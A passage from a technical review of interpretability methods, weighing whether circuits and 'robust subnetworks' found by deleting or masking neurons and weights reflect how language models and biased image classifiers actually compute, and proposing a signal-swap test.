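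But deleting the circuit for another task often did as much harm. When the circuits consisted of large components, deleting a task's own circuit, as found by one search method, damaged the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting other tasks' circuits did. These circuits contained parts that every task needs. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, but the neurons varied a lot between examples of the same task. With large components, the two search methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while circuits from a single method for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

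The other weakness is that deletion affects the signals that remain. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions. By the usual standards, the chosen neurons looked like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

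Replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had no effect when Yavuz tried it. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the country, so they couldn't have carried information about Paris. The rest of the model depended on their constant signal, which zeroing removed. A mask also sets weights to zero, so some of its harm or benefit may come from changing the overall level of the signals. De Moura Matos and colleagues saw a related effect when accuracy rose after they updated the averages in BISE's normalisation layers.

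A second experiment, on two-step questions, gave a more positive result. One such question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question that asks only for the hero into the two-step question. The preferred answer changed from the final one to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases across three models, and copying 12 random neurons never had this effect. But copying values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

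Because there were only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer alone. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

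### Which tests the robust subnetworks have passed

The papers on robust subnetworks ran some of these tests and left others out.

| Test | Closest result | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the subnetwork | Masks on frozen weights raised accuracy in *Debiasing surgeon* and BISE | A comparison with the calculation the dense network performs |
| Delete only the subnetwork | Deleting chosen weights hid the colour, while deleting the smallest ones did not | A check on functions that the search did not target |
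| Search a random network | Masks on barely trained networks stayed at chance in *Debiasing surgeon* | The same control on larger networks and with stronger searches |
| Repeat the search | Several papers report accuracy over a few seeds | Overlap of the masks, compared with chance |
| Swap internal signals | Classifiers trained to read colour from the subnetwork | The swaps themselves |

Masks over frozen weights pass the first test most clearly. For methods that also fine-tune, the best evidence comes from before fine-tuning, as in Park and colleagues' visualisation of the digits.

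The removal test is more useful for checking whether the deleted weights carried the spurious feature than for testing the kept weights. Nahon and colleagues' masks on Corrupted CIFAR-10 kept nearly the whole network, so deleting the kept weights would destroy every behaviour. On Biased MNIST, the second head failed to read the colour, which supports a causal role for the deleted weights. But the search had trained the gates to make that head fail, so a newly trained classifier is a fairer test, and the one trained on BISE's subnetwork could still read most of the colours.

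The random-network control gives mixed results. In *Debiasing surgeon*, searches on barely trained networks failed, which suggests that its masks relied on features learned in training. But Liu and colleagues' masks on a BERT with no task training show that a search can also build a classifier from general features. A search could do the same in a biased network that has learned good general features, and the robust subnetwork would then provide little evidence of how the network classified images before masking.

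None of these papers measures whether different seeds lead to the same mask. Qiu and colleagues describe core and spurious neuron groups, which are a reason to expect some overlap between masks, though the evidence for these groups is weak in image networks. If two searches gave equally accurate masks with little in common, the network would still contain robust subnetworks, but neither would be the only one that recognises digits.

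A test that swaps signals between inputs would take fairly little compute, because it needs no retraining. With a mask on individual weights, the input to each neuron splits into a sum over the kept weights and a sum over the deleted ones. For example, a dense network that has learned to associate red with 3 and green with 7 could be given a red 3. If the deleted weights carry the colour, replacing only their sums with those from a green 3 should move the network's answer towards 7. If the kept weights carry the shape, replacing only their sums with those from a red 7 should also move the answer towards 7, even though the colour is still associated with 3. Swaps between two red 3s in different handwriting should barely change the answer, and swaps for random sets of weights of the same size would show how much of any effect is disruption.
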